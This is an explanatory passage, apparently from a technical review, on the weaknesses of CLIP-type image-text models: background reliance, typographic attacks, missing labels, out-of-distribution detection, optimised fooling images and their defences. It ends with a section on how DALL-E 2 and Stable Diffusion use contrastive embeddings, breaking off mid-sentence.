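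Replacing only the backgrounds of the original photographs lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. Three classes lost little or no accuracy, while three others lost more than 50 points. Part of the drop may come from the editing model, which can leave unnatural edges or alter the object itself, so the drop doesn't measure only reliance on backgrounds.

A new viewpoint cut accuracy roughly in half without making background-driven errors much more common. This fits Tu and colleagues' earlier finding that CLIP models are comparatively weak on unusual poses. Changing the object's size also cut accuracy sharply, but it roughly doubled the share of background-driven errors for most models. A small object covers few patches, so more of the embedding has to come from its surroundings.

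Larger models were more accurate but didn't rely less on backgrounds, while models that divided the image into smaller patches did rely less on them. Of two models with the same training data, the one with 32-pixel patches had 50.7% background-driven errors after the size change, and the one with 16-pixel patches had 30.5%. The paper also credits carefully selected training data with reducing background errors, but the evidence is weak. At the same size and resolution, ViT-L/14 had 30.2% background-driven errors when trained on the selected DataComp collection and 30.1% when trained by OpenAI.

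### Written words in the picture

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and other researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers call pictures with misleading words typographic attacks.

CLIP learned to read because web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, the name on a shop sign or the brand on a box. Recognising these words makes it easier to pick the right caption out of 32,768, so the contrastive loss rewards reading. The ideal score is high for an image containing the word "iPod" paired with a caption about iPods, because the two occur together far more often than chance would predict. The loss does not distinguish between an object's name and a word written on it. The two usually agree on the web, so the training data contains few images where they conflict, such as an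 apple with an "iPod" label.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the image encoder that recognize written text. Most CLIP image encoders are transformers, which process an image in layers. Besides a vector for each image patch, the network carries an extra one, the class token, whose final value becomes the image's embedding. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from selected patches into this token.

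The researchers overlaid wrong class names on ImageNet photographs. For each layer, they trained one simple classifier to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word stayed low at first, then rose steeply in the second half of the network and ended above 99%.

They then measured what share of each head's attention to the patches went to those containing text. They ranked the heads by this score and switched them off one after another by setting their contribution to the class token to zero. A head stayed on if switching it off didn't improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point or when switching off ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. They switched off at most 10.1% of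 a model's heads.

Turning these attention heads off raised an open ViT-L model's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on RTA-100, which contains photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary ImageNet photographs (79.8% before and 79.5% after), but it fell by 1.2 points on dishes and 1.7 points on aircraft. A further experiment left the heads on and varied only how strongly they attended to the image patches. Misleading words had more effect when the heads attended more strongly, which is good evidence that these heads cause the error.

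The selected heads also respond to incidental text. In one ViT-B model, some ordinary ImageNet photographs activated the highest-scoring head more than others did, and many of them contained watermarks or copyright notices.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled images. They trained a network to split each head's output into many features, most of which are inactive for any given image, and collected the images that activated each feature most. A feature probably stood for a kind of object if these images resembled one another, for example because they all showed mallards, and for text if they had only printed text in common. A second measure was the share of a feature's activity that came from patches with text. In the last fifth of the layers, the two measures picked out mostly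 the same heads.

The table gives average accuracy (%) for five open CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to the very large ViT-bigG/14. The last three columns show results on sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Hufe's selection | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu, by similarity of images | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
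| Liu, by activity from text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Liu, by similarity, only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The version in the last row turns off a head only when its output is stronger than it usually is for pictures without text. This almost eliminates the loss on ordinary photographs but reduces the protection. With every method, about three in ten RTA-100 pictures still get a wrong label. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the text, since the models also mislabel nearly a fifth of ordinary photographs.

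Hufe's team also tested a CLIP-type model for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding text to the images lowered its accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and switching off the attention heads that process text in images restored up to 19.3 points. This only protects systems that use the final embedding, because the text can still be present in the patch vectors, which many language models take as input.

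### A list without the right label

The suitcase X-ray labelled "dog" with 95% confidence was a made-up example of a picture that no label fits. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues tested this problem on a large scale in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024). Six models, including CLIP and SigLIP, classified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice. The models first chose from all 1,000 class names. The researchers then removed the correct name from each image's list, so every answer in the second round was wrong. Low scores for these answers would at least have allowed a user to reject them.

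The scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well. For CLIP, a softmax score threshold that kept 95% of the 31,023 correct first-round answers also accepted about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong second-round answers, so only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct kept only 3.4% of the correct answers. For LanguageBind, the best of the six models, 54.7% of the accepted answers were correct at the first threshold, and the stricter one kept 10.5% of the correct answers.

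Removing the correct label makes a hard test because similar classes stay on the list. If a photograph shows a Kuvasz and "Kuvasz" is missing, the list still contains "Great Pyrenees", another large white dog. A high score for that label is an understandable mistake, and it doesn't tell us how CLIP would score a suitcase X-ray.

The percentages also depend on the mix of images. The test has more wrong second-round answers than correct first-round ones, which would be unusual in practice. If only one in 100 images showed an object missing from the list and the error rates stayed the same, CLIP with the looser threshold would accept about 69 wrong answers of this kind for every 5,800 correct ones. These errors would matter less in a search engine for holiday photographs than in a robot.

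Offering every noun in the dictionary as a label would probably not solve the problem of missing labels, because a longer list gives the right label more competitors. When Miller and colleagues gradually added related classes from WordNet, a large database of English words, both accuracy and the detection of unknown objects got worse.

### Negative labels

Miller's team also tried adding random strings, such as "braxl", to the list of labels instead of real words. If one of these strings gets the highest score, the system reports that the object is unknown. The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 strings.

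| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unknown objects still given a real label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 57.3% | 70% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 69.0% | 52% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 68.4% | 46% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 69.1% | 42% |

Without the added strings, the last column would be 100% for every model. The strings caught 30% of CLIP's wrong answers and over half of LanguageBind's, but they also scored higher than the correct label for thousands of images that the models had classified correctly. For some models, including CLIP, adding the strings made thresholds on the score work little better, partly because the strings sometimes caught only errors that already had low confidence. Some strings worked much better than others ("awy" was especially effective with ImageBind), and the researchers don't know why.

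The team also tried random vectors with the same mean and spread as the text embeddings of the class names. With 2,500 of these, SigLIP gave a real label to only 2,258 of the 50,000 unknown objects, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%. The vectors had almost no effect on CoCa, another of the six models. The effect of random vectors, which aren't embeddings of any text, seems to depend on how each model arranges its embedding space.

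Systems that locate objects in a picture have the same problem. Miller's team tested seven of them with label lists that contained none of the objects annotated in the picture. Although most of the systems already had a "background" option, they reported on average between about 20 and 300 objects per image, all of them wrong. Adding 100 random vectors removed three quarters of these errors for OV-DETR and lowered its standard score only from 43.0 to 42.6. For Detic, adding them removed every error but also all but 371 of its 14,670 correct detections.

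### How well detection works

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each image a confidence score. Researchers usually rate the detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

In 2022, Yifei Ming and other researchers proposed maximum concept matching, a simple detector that has become a standard point of comparison. It takes the highest softmax probability over the labels, usually with the scale $t$ at 1 instead of 100. If there are $K$ labels with cosines $s_1,\dots,s_K$, which lie close together, the logarithm of that probability is approximately

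$$s_{\max}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j-\log K$$

The score therefore measures how far the best label is above the average label. At a scale of 100, it mainly measures how far the best label is above the next best. The change can help when several labels fit equally well, because if a photograph matches both "Kuvasz" and "Great Pyrenees", both labels are still well above the average. But like any softmax score, it stays the same when all the cosines drop by the same amount.

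The raw cosine keeps this information, but it was the worst of the three scores in Miller's test. CLIP reached an AUROC of 72.2% with the highest cosine, 79.7% with the highest softmax probability and 80.2% with the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. The overall level of the cosines varies between images for reasons unrelated to whether a label fits, and comparing labels removes this variation. However, all the test images were ordinary photographs, and the level could be more informative for an X-ray or an image of static.

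Newer methods add more information. In a 2025 paper, Rubinstein's team averaged the entropy over five CLIP models to tell a photograph's main object from its background, and reached 89.6%. That is ten points above Miller's result, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because background is much easier to tell from a listed object than one dog breed is from another. Saito and colleagues' GP-Adapter instead adds labelled examples of every class.

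Detectors with similarly high AUROCs can also differ in ways that matter in use. On Rubinstein's object-finding test, a detector that used the correct label scored 90.1%, only half a point more than one that used averaged entropy. But when the detectors chose which object to classify in Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 96.0% with the first and 86.8% with the second.

### Random words in the label

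Users can also add text to the correct labels. One popular method uses a language model to describe each class, then turns the descriptions into sentences such as "a hen, which has a red comb" and "a hen, which has short wings". The score for "hen" is the average over its sentences. This improves accuracy, plausibly because CLIP compares the image with the described features.

In 2023, Karsten Roth and colleagues tested this explanation with WaffleCLIP, which replaces descriptions written by a language model with random words and characters. The random text worked about as well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from something other than the descriptions' meaning.

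Averaging can explain most of the benefit from random words. A sentence's embedding depends on its exact wording as well as its class, and averaging over many wordings partly cancels the differences due to wording. CLIP's developers got a similar benefit from averaging 80 ordinary sentence templates. If every class also gets the same random words, any effect these words have independent of the class shifts all the labels' scores equally and cancels in the softmax.

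CLIP could still be using meaning in this test, because every sentence contains the class name, and without it accuracy would presumably drop to the level of guessing. Descriptions could also help in some cases, since similar overall accuracy can hide gains on some test sets and losses on others, and a description has little to add when the model already knows the name. A stricter test would remove the names and let the model classify from the descriptions alone.

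Random text can cause errors when it is used as a separate label. When Miller added 2,500 random strings to the label list as negative labels, 2,366 images that CLIP had classified correctly matched one of the strings better than the right name. Averaging can largely undo the change that random text makes to an embedding when it appears next to a class name, but a string that is its own label causes an error whenever it matches the image better than the other labels do.

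### A search for unexpected components

The tests above start from a suspected weakness, so they can't find errors that nobody thought of. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched CLIP's image embeddings for features that had an unexpectedly large influence on a label's score. They trained a network on ImageNet images to describe each embedding as a combination of at most 64 components chosen from a dictionary of 30,000. They named each component based on the images that activated it most.

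To measure a component's influence on a score $y$, they multiplied its activation $a_j$ by the rate at which the score changes with it:

$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A component's influence on a class score approximates how much the score would fall if the component were absent. For each class, the researchers first recorded every component's usual influence on real images of the class. Then, on images of other things that still scored high for that class, they flagged components whose influence was more than three standard deviations above the usual level. Suppose a component for construction machines normally adds 0.001 to the score for the bird label "crane", with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it adds 0.02 for a picture of a building site, it is 9.5 standard deviations above the usual level.

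After inspecting the flagged components by hand, Dreyer and colleagues had over 220 failure cases, which fell into four types:

- words with several meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- written words in the picture
- spurious cues, such as a typical background

The figure of 220 depends on the threshold, on ImageNet's 1,000 class names and on what the researchers judged to be a failure, so it isn't an error rate. The search covers only the last layer, but it shows that these errors aren't limited to a few famous examples. The same four types appeared in models of several sizes.

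The researchers then tested how well CLIP's text labels and linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings separate real images of a class from the misleading ones they had found. Text labels were more robust against spurious cues, but much worse with ambiguous words and text written in the image. This makes sense, because a linear classifier learns each class from images and isn't given the word "crane", so it can't confuse the bird with the machine. But it also learns anything else that the training images of a class have in common, including spurious cues. Larger models did better on all the tests. Templates such as "an image of a crane" helped against text in the image but did less to resolve ambiguous words, since the template fits the machine as well as the bird.

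The same team found a spurious cue in a melanoma classifier trained on embeddings from a CLIP-type model for skin images. Two of the components with the most influence on the answer "not melanoma" represented a red or pink tint. When the team added red to the test images, the share of melanomas the classifier recognised fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a new classifier on embeddings in which they had randomly varied the red component. Adding red lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 percentage points. The correction required no change to the encoder, but the team first had to discover that the tint was affecting the diagnosis.

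## Searches for meaningless inputs that score highly

A computer search can produce images that show nothing recognisable but still get confident labels. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved patterns and static-like pictures that photograph and handwritten-digit classifiers labelled with more than 99% confidence. They suggested that a classifier divides all possible images among its classes, so each class's region is far larger than the area its training images occupy.

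Newer classifiers have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black image and changed one random colour value at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the confidence in a chosen label. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the median confidence reached 99.6% after 3.6% of the pixels had been changed. Retraining the last layer with such images as an extra class slowed the search but didn't stop it.

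These confidences only measure how well each label fits relative to the others. CLIP's raw cosine similarity could in principle stay low for a meaningless image and so reveal that it is meaningless. Two projects tested this by searching for meaningless images with high cosine similarities.

### One image for ten titles

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that matches many captions at once. Their captions were the titles and artists of ten famous works, including the *Mona Lisa*, *Guernica* and *The Starry Night*. The search minimised

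$$L(x)=-\min_{k}\,s(x,c_k)$$

where $s(x,c_k)$ is the cosine similarity between the image $x$ and caption $c_k$. This raises the lowest of the ten scores. Each step improves the match with whichever title currently fits worst, and at the next step that may be a different one. Raising the average could instead favour an image that matches only some of the titles. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have a higher average than three scores of 0.4, but a lower minimum.

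The team made the first image by gradient descent, starting from random pixels and using the model's weights to calculate how each pixel should change. They made the second by altering an existing picture, changing each colour value by at most 15 out of 255 brightness levels. For the third, they used an evolutionary method that needs only the model's scores, not its weights, to search among the pictures that Stable Diffusion's image decoder can produce.

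| Image | Cosine with the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Real artworks, each with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Gradient descent from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Altered picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32 to 0.38 |

Each of the three images would rank above the real work in a search for any of the ten titles. The scores are closest for *Las Meninas*, where the evolved image and the painting both round to 0.33.

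The random noise had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the caption "Random noise image", about as high as the paintings had with their titles. CLIP has apparently learned something about what noise looks like, so static may be less far outside its training data than a theoretical input with zero probability in training. The gradient-descent image also looks much like noise, but it scored only 0.24 with that caption and more than twice as high with the titles.

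The altered picture still resembles the original, despite some visible artefacts, but the cosine between their embeddings is only 0.29. That is lower than the average of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues found between two arbitrary photographs, though they may have used a different CLIP model. When the researchers blurred one part of an optimised image at a time, the scores usually fell by 0.1 to 0.2, wherever the blur was. The image therefore isn't a collage with a small *Mona Lisa* in one corner and a *Guernica* in another.

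### Spread to other captions

Freiberger's team also optimised images for 25 ImageNet classes and compared them with the validation photographs of each class. The image made by gradient descent scored higher than 99.92% of these photographs did on their own class label. It also scored higher than 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, whose labels the search did not use.

An image optimised for some terms can also score highly for others, which the researchers attribute to the terms' related meanings. They tested this with kinds of dogs, vegetables, motor vehicles and musical instruments, optimising one image for half of the terms in each group. The scores for the other half were mostly only slightly lower.

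Related meanings are probably only part of the explanation. CLIP's text embeddings all lie in one region of the space, so moving an image's embedding towards 25 captions also moves it somewhat closer to the rest. The three images optimised for artworks show both effects. With the unrelated caption "Random noise image", they scored 0.22 to 0.27, well below their scores for the titles but above the 0.12 to 0.18 that the real artworks scored with the same caption.

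Even images optimised for all 1,000 ImageNet labels at once scored at least as high as most of the real photographs. The method also worked on SigLIP, even though SigLIP's loss depends on the absolute level of the scores.

### Attempts to prevent it

Freiberger and colleagues suspected that the modality gap allows meaningless images to score highly. Because of the gap, they argued, real photographs reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with a fitting caption, while an image unlike any photograph might get closer to the caption. To test this, they halved the gap by moving all image embeddings and all text embeddings a quarter of the way towards each other. The table shows the share of photographs from the 25 classes that scored lower than the optimised image.

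| Search method | Ordinary model | Same image, narrower gap | New image made for the narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Altered picture | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The shift made the old images nearly useless. This is weak evidence about the cause, because almost any change to the scoring could spoil an image optimised for the old version. The new images in the last column are more informative. They were less successful than the originals, but still outscored between 39% and 63% of the real photographs.

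We can see why the shift helps by writing out the score. If every caption embedding $y$ moves by a vector $v$, an image $x$ gets the new score

$$x\cdot(y+v)=x\cdot y+x\cdot v$$

apart from rescaling. The extra term is the same for all captions, so the image's best label doesn't change. But the term differs between images. Since $v$ points from the captions towards the photographs, it is larger for a typical photograph than for an image that has moved towards the captions. The shift therefore gives real photographs an advantage in the competition for each caption.

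*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* proves that such a shift does not change the chosen label if it is at right angles to the differences between the captions. In its experiments, narrowing the gap made labels more stable when the researchers added random noise to the embeddings, stored them with less precision or reworded the text. These changes weren't optimised to mislead the model, so the results support Freiberger's explanation only indirectly.

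One of the two other defences Freiberger's team tried was a separate network trained to recognise altered pictures. It classified 99.01% of its test images correctly. Half of the test images were fooling images, all from one search method and one CLIP model. Fooling images would be much rarer in a real collection. If the network misclassifies 1% of each kind of image and one image in 10,000 is a fooling image, it will flag about 100 harmless pictures for each fooling image it catches.

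The other defence was to retrain CLIP to match noise and fooling images with a special label. This lowered the scores of the old fooling image, but a new search found another that scored about as high as the average real photograph. Retraining on fooling images had also failed to protect the classifiers in *SPOOF*.

Search engines can also correct for hubs, which are items that match too many queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested one such correction, which relies on a set of sample queries. An optimised image came first for 85% of all captions on average without the correction, and for none with it. But when the researchers optimised an image for a group of related captions, it still came first for 95% of them after the correction, down from 100%, because the sample queries were too general to reveal the problem.

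### Coloured dots on a white canvas

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, tested how little an image needs to contain to match one chosen target better than 999 others. Their search is very simple:

1. Start with a white image of 224 × 224 pixels. It has 150,528 colour values, three for each pixel.
2. Pick a value at random that hasn't changed yet and replace it with a random one.
3. Compute the cosine similarity with the target. Keep the change if the similarity rises, and undo it otherwise.
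4. Stop after 50,000 attempts.

The result looks like a white page with scattered coloured dots. The researchers tested a CLIP model from the OpenCLIP collection with ImageNet labels such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel" and with captions from Flickr30k, where each target was the average embedding of a photograph's five captions. They also tested DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without text. Its targets were the average embeddings of 50 photographs from each ImageNet class. The table gives mean cosines with the target, except in the last two rows.

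| | OpenCLIP, ImageNet labels | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White canvas | 0.176 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Canvas with random dots | 0.138 | 0.101 | −0.020 |
| Optimised image | 0.331 | 0.351 | 0.537 |
| Real photographs | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.580 |
| Colour values changed | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
| Target ranked first of 1,000 | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |

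For the ImageNet labels, changing about 440 values made the chosen label the best match in 94.1% of cases and put it in the top five in 98.5%, even though the search only raised the cosine similarity between the input and that label and never compared it with the other labels.

Filtering by raw score wouldn't remove these images either. A filter that required a cosine of at least 0.3 would keep an average dotted canvas but reject an average photograph paired with its correct label. With Flickr30k captions, the optimised images score only slightly higher than the photographs, probably because a detailed caption fits its own photograph better than a class name does.

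### Random dots and other starting images

The white canvas and the random dots are controls. For each target, the random image had as many changed values as the optimised image, but their positions and colours were random. The target was the random image's best match in 0.1% of cases, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000. In both CLIP tests, random dots lowered the cosine similarity below that of the empty canvas. The optimised images therefore succeed because of how the changes were selected, not because they are dots on white.

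The starting image also matters. With CLIP, the search made the target label rank first for only 35.3% of the ImageNet labels when it started from a black canvas, and for 0.1% when it started from random noise. Gupta and colleagues explain that on a plain background the accepted changes make up most of the image's content, while in dense noise they have little influence. This may explain why the search fails in noise, but it can't explain the difference between black and white canvases, which are equally plain.

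The *SPOOK* search may have failed from a noisy start only because its method was too weak, so the failure doesn't show that CLIP gives low scores to all noise-like images. The search changes one value at a time and found few improvements in noise. Freiberger's gradient descent also began with random pixels, but it could change every pixel at each step and reached 0.54 on ten captions at once.

### Blending, other encoders and compression

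The researchers tested whether a dotted canvas is just a faint version of the target object by blending it with a real photograph of the target in small steps. The score dropped sharply once some of the photograph was mixed in, and recovered only when the photograph dominated. If the two images had similar features, the blends should also have matched the target, so the researchers conclude that the two images reach a high score in different ways.

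That is plausible, but blending weakens the dots and lays a detailed picture over them, which could destroy a fragile pattern whatever its features were. A useful comparison would be a blend of two photographs of different spaniels, which might also score lower than either photograph alone.

Tests on other encoders give clearer evidence. When the team showed images optimised for one CLIP model to another whose image encoder uses larger patches, the intended label ranked first in only 1.1% of cases. On DINOv3, the figure was 0.6%. An image with real features of a spaniel should do much better on any good encoder. There was slight transfer between the two CLIP models, though, since the median rank of the intended label was 176, compared with about 500 for guessing.

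The patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved transferred much better. Two ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different initial weights gave the same label to 64% of them, while classifiers with different architectures did so for about 20%. Many of the patterns contained recognisable elements of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. These elements would be useful to any network that has learned the class, whereas the position of a single green dot probably matters to only one network.

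Ordinary image processing also makes the dotted canvases less effective. The team tested this on 64 targets for each combination of encoder and target type. The table shows how often CLIP still ranked the intended ImageNet label first after processing.

| Change to the finished image | Target ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 93.8% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 14.1% |
| Slight blur | 18.8% |
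| Shrinking to half size and enlarging again | 14.1% |
| Cropping to the central 90% | 4.7% |

A website that compresses every upload would therefore stop most of these images from scoring highly. This doesn't show that compression is a reliable defence, because the search didn't select for images that survive it.

### Weighing the explanations

DINOv3 has no text encoder and therefore no modality gap between images and texts. The search still put the chosen class first in 85.8% of cases, so a modality gap isn't necessary for fooling an encoder with a single target. The rate fell from 96.5% in the smallest of the three DINOv3 models tested to 72.5% in the largest.

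The explanation Nguyen's team gave for classifiers applies to all these cases, because an encoder learns from only a tiny fraction of all possible images. An input has 150,528 colour values, while the CLIP model's embedding has only 512 numbers, so a vast number of different images can have nearly the same embedding, and most of them would be unrecognisable to us. Such images are therefore to be expected, but this doesn't explain why a search this simple finds them after a few hundred changes.

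When Gupta's team used image embeddings instead of captions as targets for CLIP, the share of inputs that matched their own target best fell from 94.1% to 27.8% on ImageNet and from 87.6% to 41.2% on Flickr30k. They suggest that a caption is a broader target than an image. This fits the modality-gap explanation, but image targets can't be difficult in general, since DINOv3's targets are also made from images. CLIP's image embeddings lie close together, so an input that gets near one may also get near many others. The optimised ImageNet inputs reached an average cosine of 0.62 with their image targets, but most still matched another target better.

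The gap's role is clearer when one image matches many captions. In ImageBind, a contrastive model for six kinds of data, Zhang and colleagues found that captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.311 with their own photographs but 0.454 with the centre of all the captions. An image at that centre would score higher than the right photograph for a typical caption. Their optimised image did not reach the centre, but it had an average similarity of 0.392 and ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions in a collection of 5,000 photographs.

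When the queries were photographs instead of captions, an optimised image ranked first for only 5.5% of them. Zhang's team thinks this is because images are already close to other images, which makes the right one harder to outscore. But the tests also used different material. The captions described everyday scenes, while the photographs were all of birds and the search covered only 200 pictures. The optimised image still ranked in the top ten for 87.7% of the photographs, so completely closing the gap between images and captions might not solve the problem.

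On this evidence, the modality gap probably makes it easier to match many captions with one image but isn't the underlying cause. Freiberger's results with a narrower gap fit this view, since new fooling images became weaker but didn't disappear. However, half of the gap remained, so the results aren't conclusive.

### What happens without a search

Optimisation can find meaningless images that score highly, but users are unlikely to encounter such images by chance. Most random images score far lower. Random noise had low cosine similarities with the ten artwork titles, and random dots matched their targets no better than guessing.

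Ordinary photographs sometimes match far too many captions. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) reports that CLIP matches many images in a standard collection to more than 100 captions each. In Zhang's test, where every photograph had five captions, the photograph that ranked first most often did so for 102 captions, at least 97 of them wrongly. The optimised image ranked first about 200 times as often as that photograph.

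Someone who searches a private photo collection is therefore unlikely to find anything like a dotted canvas that scores as a spaniel. The risk is higher where other people can add images and benefit from a high rank, as in a shop or a public search engine. It is also higher when a program changes an image to raise its match score, because the program is then doing the same kind of search, even if nobody intends to fool the model.

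## Generators that take a contrastive embedding as input

A program can use a contrastive model to generate images either by changing an image until its match score rises or by giving a generator an embedding as input. The second method is called conditioning. The generator learns which kinds of image go with which embeddings by training on many pairs of the two. The result depends on whether the embedding contains the details the user asked for and whether it resembles the embeddings the generator was trained on.

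### How DALL-E 2 turns a caption into a picture

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, passes a caption through three stages, as Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A network called the prior takes the caption and its text embedding and generates an image embedding, the kind of vector that CLIP's image encoder might produce for a fitting picture.
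3. A second network, the decoder, turns the image embedding into a picture of 64 × 64 pixels. Two more networks enlarge it to 1,024 × 1,024.

The decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The best version of the prior is also a diffusion model, but it produces an image embedding instead of a picture. It generates two embeddings and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the text embedding.

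If $y$ is the caption, $x$ a picture and $z$ the picture's image embedding, the system as a whole models

$$p(x\mid y)=p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y)$$

The prior provides the first factor and the decoder the second. The split works because CLIP always gives the same picture the same embedding.

A prior is useful even though CLIP's training gives matching texts and images similar vectors. A caption such as "a dog in a park" fits many pictures with different embeddings, and the prior produces one of those embeddings. The decoder has also been trained only on image embeddings, which the modality gap separates from text embeddings.

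### Vectors the decoder never met in training

In training, every vector that the decoder received came from a real picture. For any other vector $z$, the distribution that the decoder is supposed to learn doesn't exist. By definition,

$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{p(x,z)}{p(z)}$$

and if no picture has the embedding $z$, this is 0/0, as it was for the ideal match score of an image with zero probability. The decoder will still draw something. What it draws depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned from other vectors.

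Most possible vectors are unfamiliar in this sense. Ramesh's team found that 319 directions in the 1,024-dimensional space are enough to reconstruct image embeddings with an average error below 1%. A vector pointing in a random direction would have about 69% of its squared length outside the subspace they span.

Text embeddings are a milder case. The researchers trained small versions of the system and gave the decoder text embeddings in place of image embeddings. They then measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated pictures are closer to those of real ones.

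| Input | Decoder's training | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Image embedding from the prior | image embeddings | 7.99 |
| Text embedding | text embeddings | 9.16 |
| Text embedding | image embeddings | 16.55 |

The second and third rows use the same kind of input, so a lack of information in the text embeddings can't explain the difference between them. Most of the damage in the third row comes from giving the decoder a kind of vector it wasn't trained on. Ramesh and colleagues still describe the pictures made from text embeddings as reasonable. The decoder evidently generalises some way across the modality gap, perhaps helped by the caption, which it can also receive directly.

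The full system has a smaller advantage over a decoder trained on text embeddings. People preferred the full system's pictures for realism in 57.0% of comparisons and for matching the caption in 53.1%, both with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the caption result is barely distinguishable from a tie.

DALL-E 2 can also edit a picture using a vector that no encoder produced. To turn an adult lion into a cub, it subtracts the text embedding of "a photo of an adult lion" from that of "a photo of lion cub" and rotates the picture's embedding towards the difference. The subtraction removes whatever the two text embeddings share, including most of their offset from the image embeddings. The researchers stopped the rotation between a quarter and half of the way there, which probably keeps the vector close enough to real image embeddings for the decoder to handle.

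### What the image embedding keeps

The decoder can also show what an image embedding contains. The researchers encoded a picture with CLIP, decoded the embedding several times and compared the results. The embedding had presumably retained the features that appeared in every version and lost those that changed.

DALL-E 2 often gave colours and sizes to the wrong object. In pictures made from difficult test images, it swapped the colours of two objects or changed their relative size. It also struggled more with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube" than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that works from the caption without a CLIP embedding. Ramesh's team suspected that the CLIP embedding doesn't explicitly link attributes to objects. This fits the theoretical argument that a vector made by adding up concepts can't represent such links.

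The DALL-E 2 decoder kept GLIDE's separate input for the caption because the researchers hoped it would supply what CLIP missed, but it helped little. This is possibly because the decoder trained without the caption half the time but nearly always had the image embedding, so it may have learned to rely on the embedding. The mixed-up colours therefore don't prove that CLIP's vector lacks the information, since the decoder may have failed to use information that was there.

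For an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith", but the decoder kept drawing apples and never drew an iPod. These results are compatible because CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so "iPod" led by only about 0.085 in cosine similarity. The embedding can contain both the apple and the written word, and the decoder learned from pictures in which words on paper appear as text rather than as the objects they name.

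The paper's usual method for making variations starts from noise computed from the original picture. That noise retains details that the embedding lacks, so some of the apple may have come from the noise. Still, the generator can clearly produce a correct picture even when the classification is wrong.

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that DALL-E 2 often drew both meanings of an ambiguous noun in one picture. A word could also change two objects at once, or appear as one object and alter the properties of another. An ideal prior would avoid the first error by choosing one meaning per picture, because few real photographs show both meanings of a word like "bat" (the animal and the sports equipment).

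### How Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder

Stable Diffusion has no prior and doesn't use CLIP's image encoder. Its first versions take the outputs of CLIP's text encoder directly:

1. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It accepts at most 77.
2. It produces one vector for each token, which also reflects other words in the prompt.
3. The generator, a diffusion model, removes noise step by step. At each step, every position in the unfinished picture takes in information from the token vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention.

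If $q$ is a vector computed from one position in the picture, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are two vectors of length $d$ computed from token $i$, the position receives

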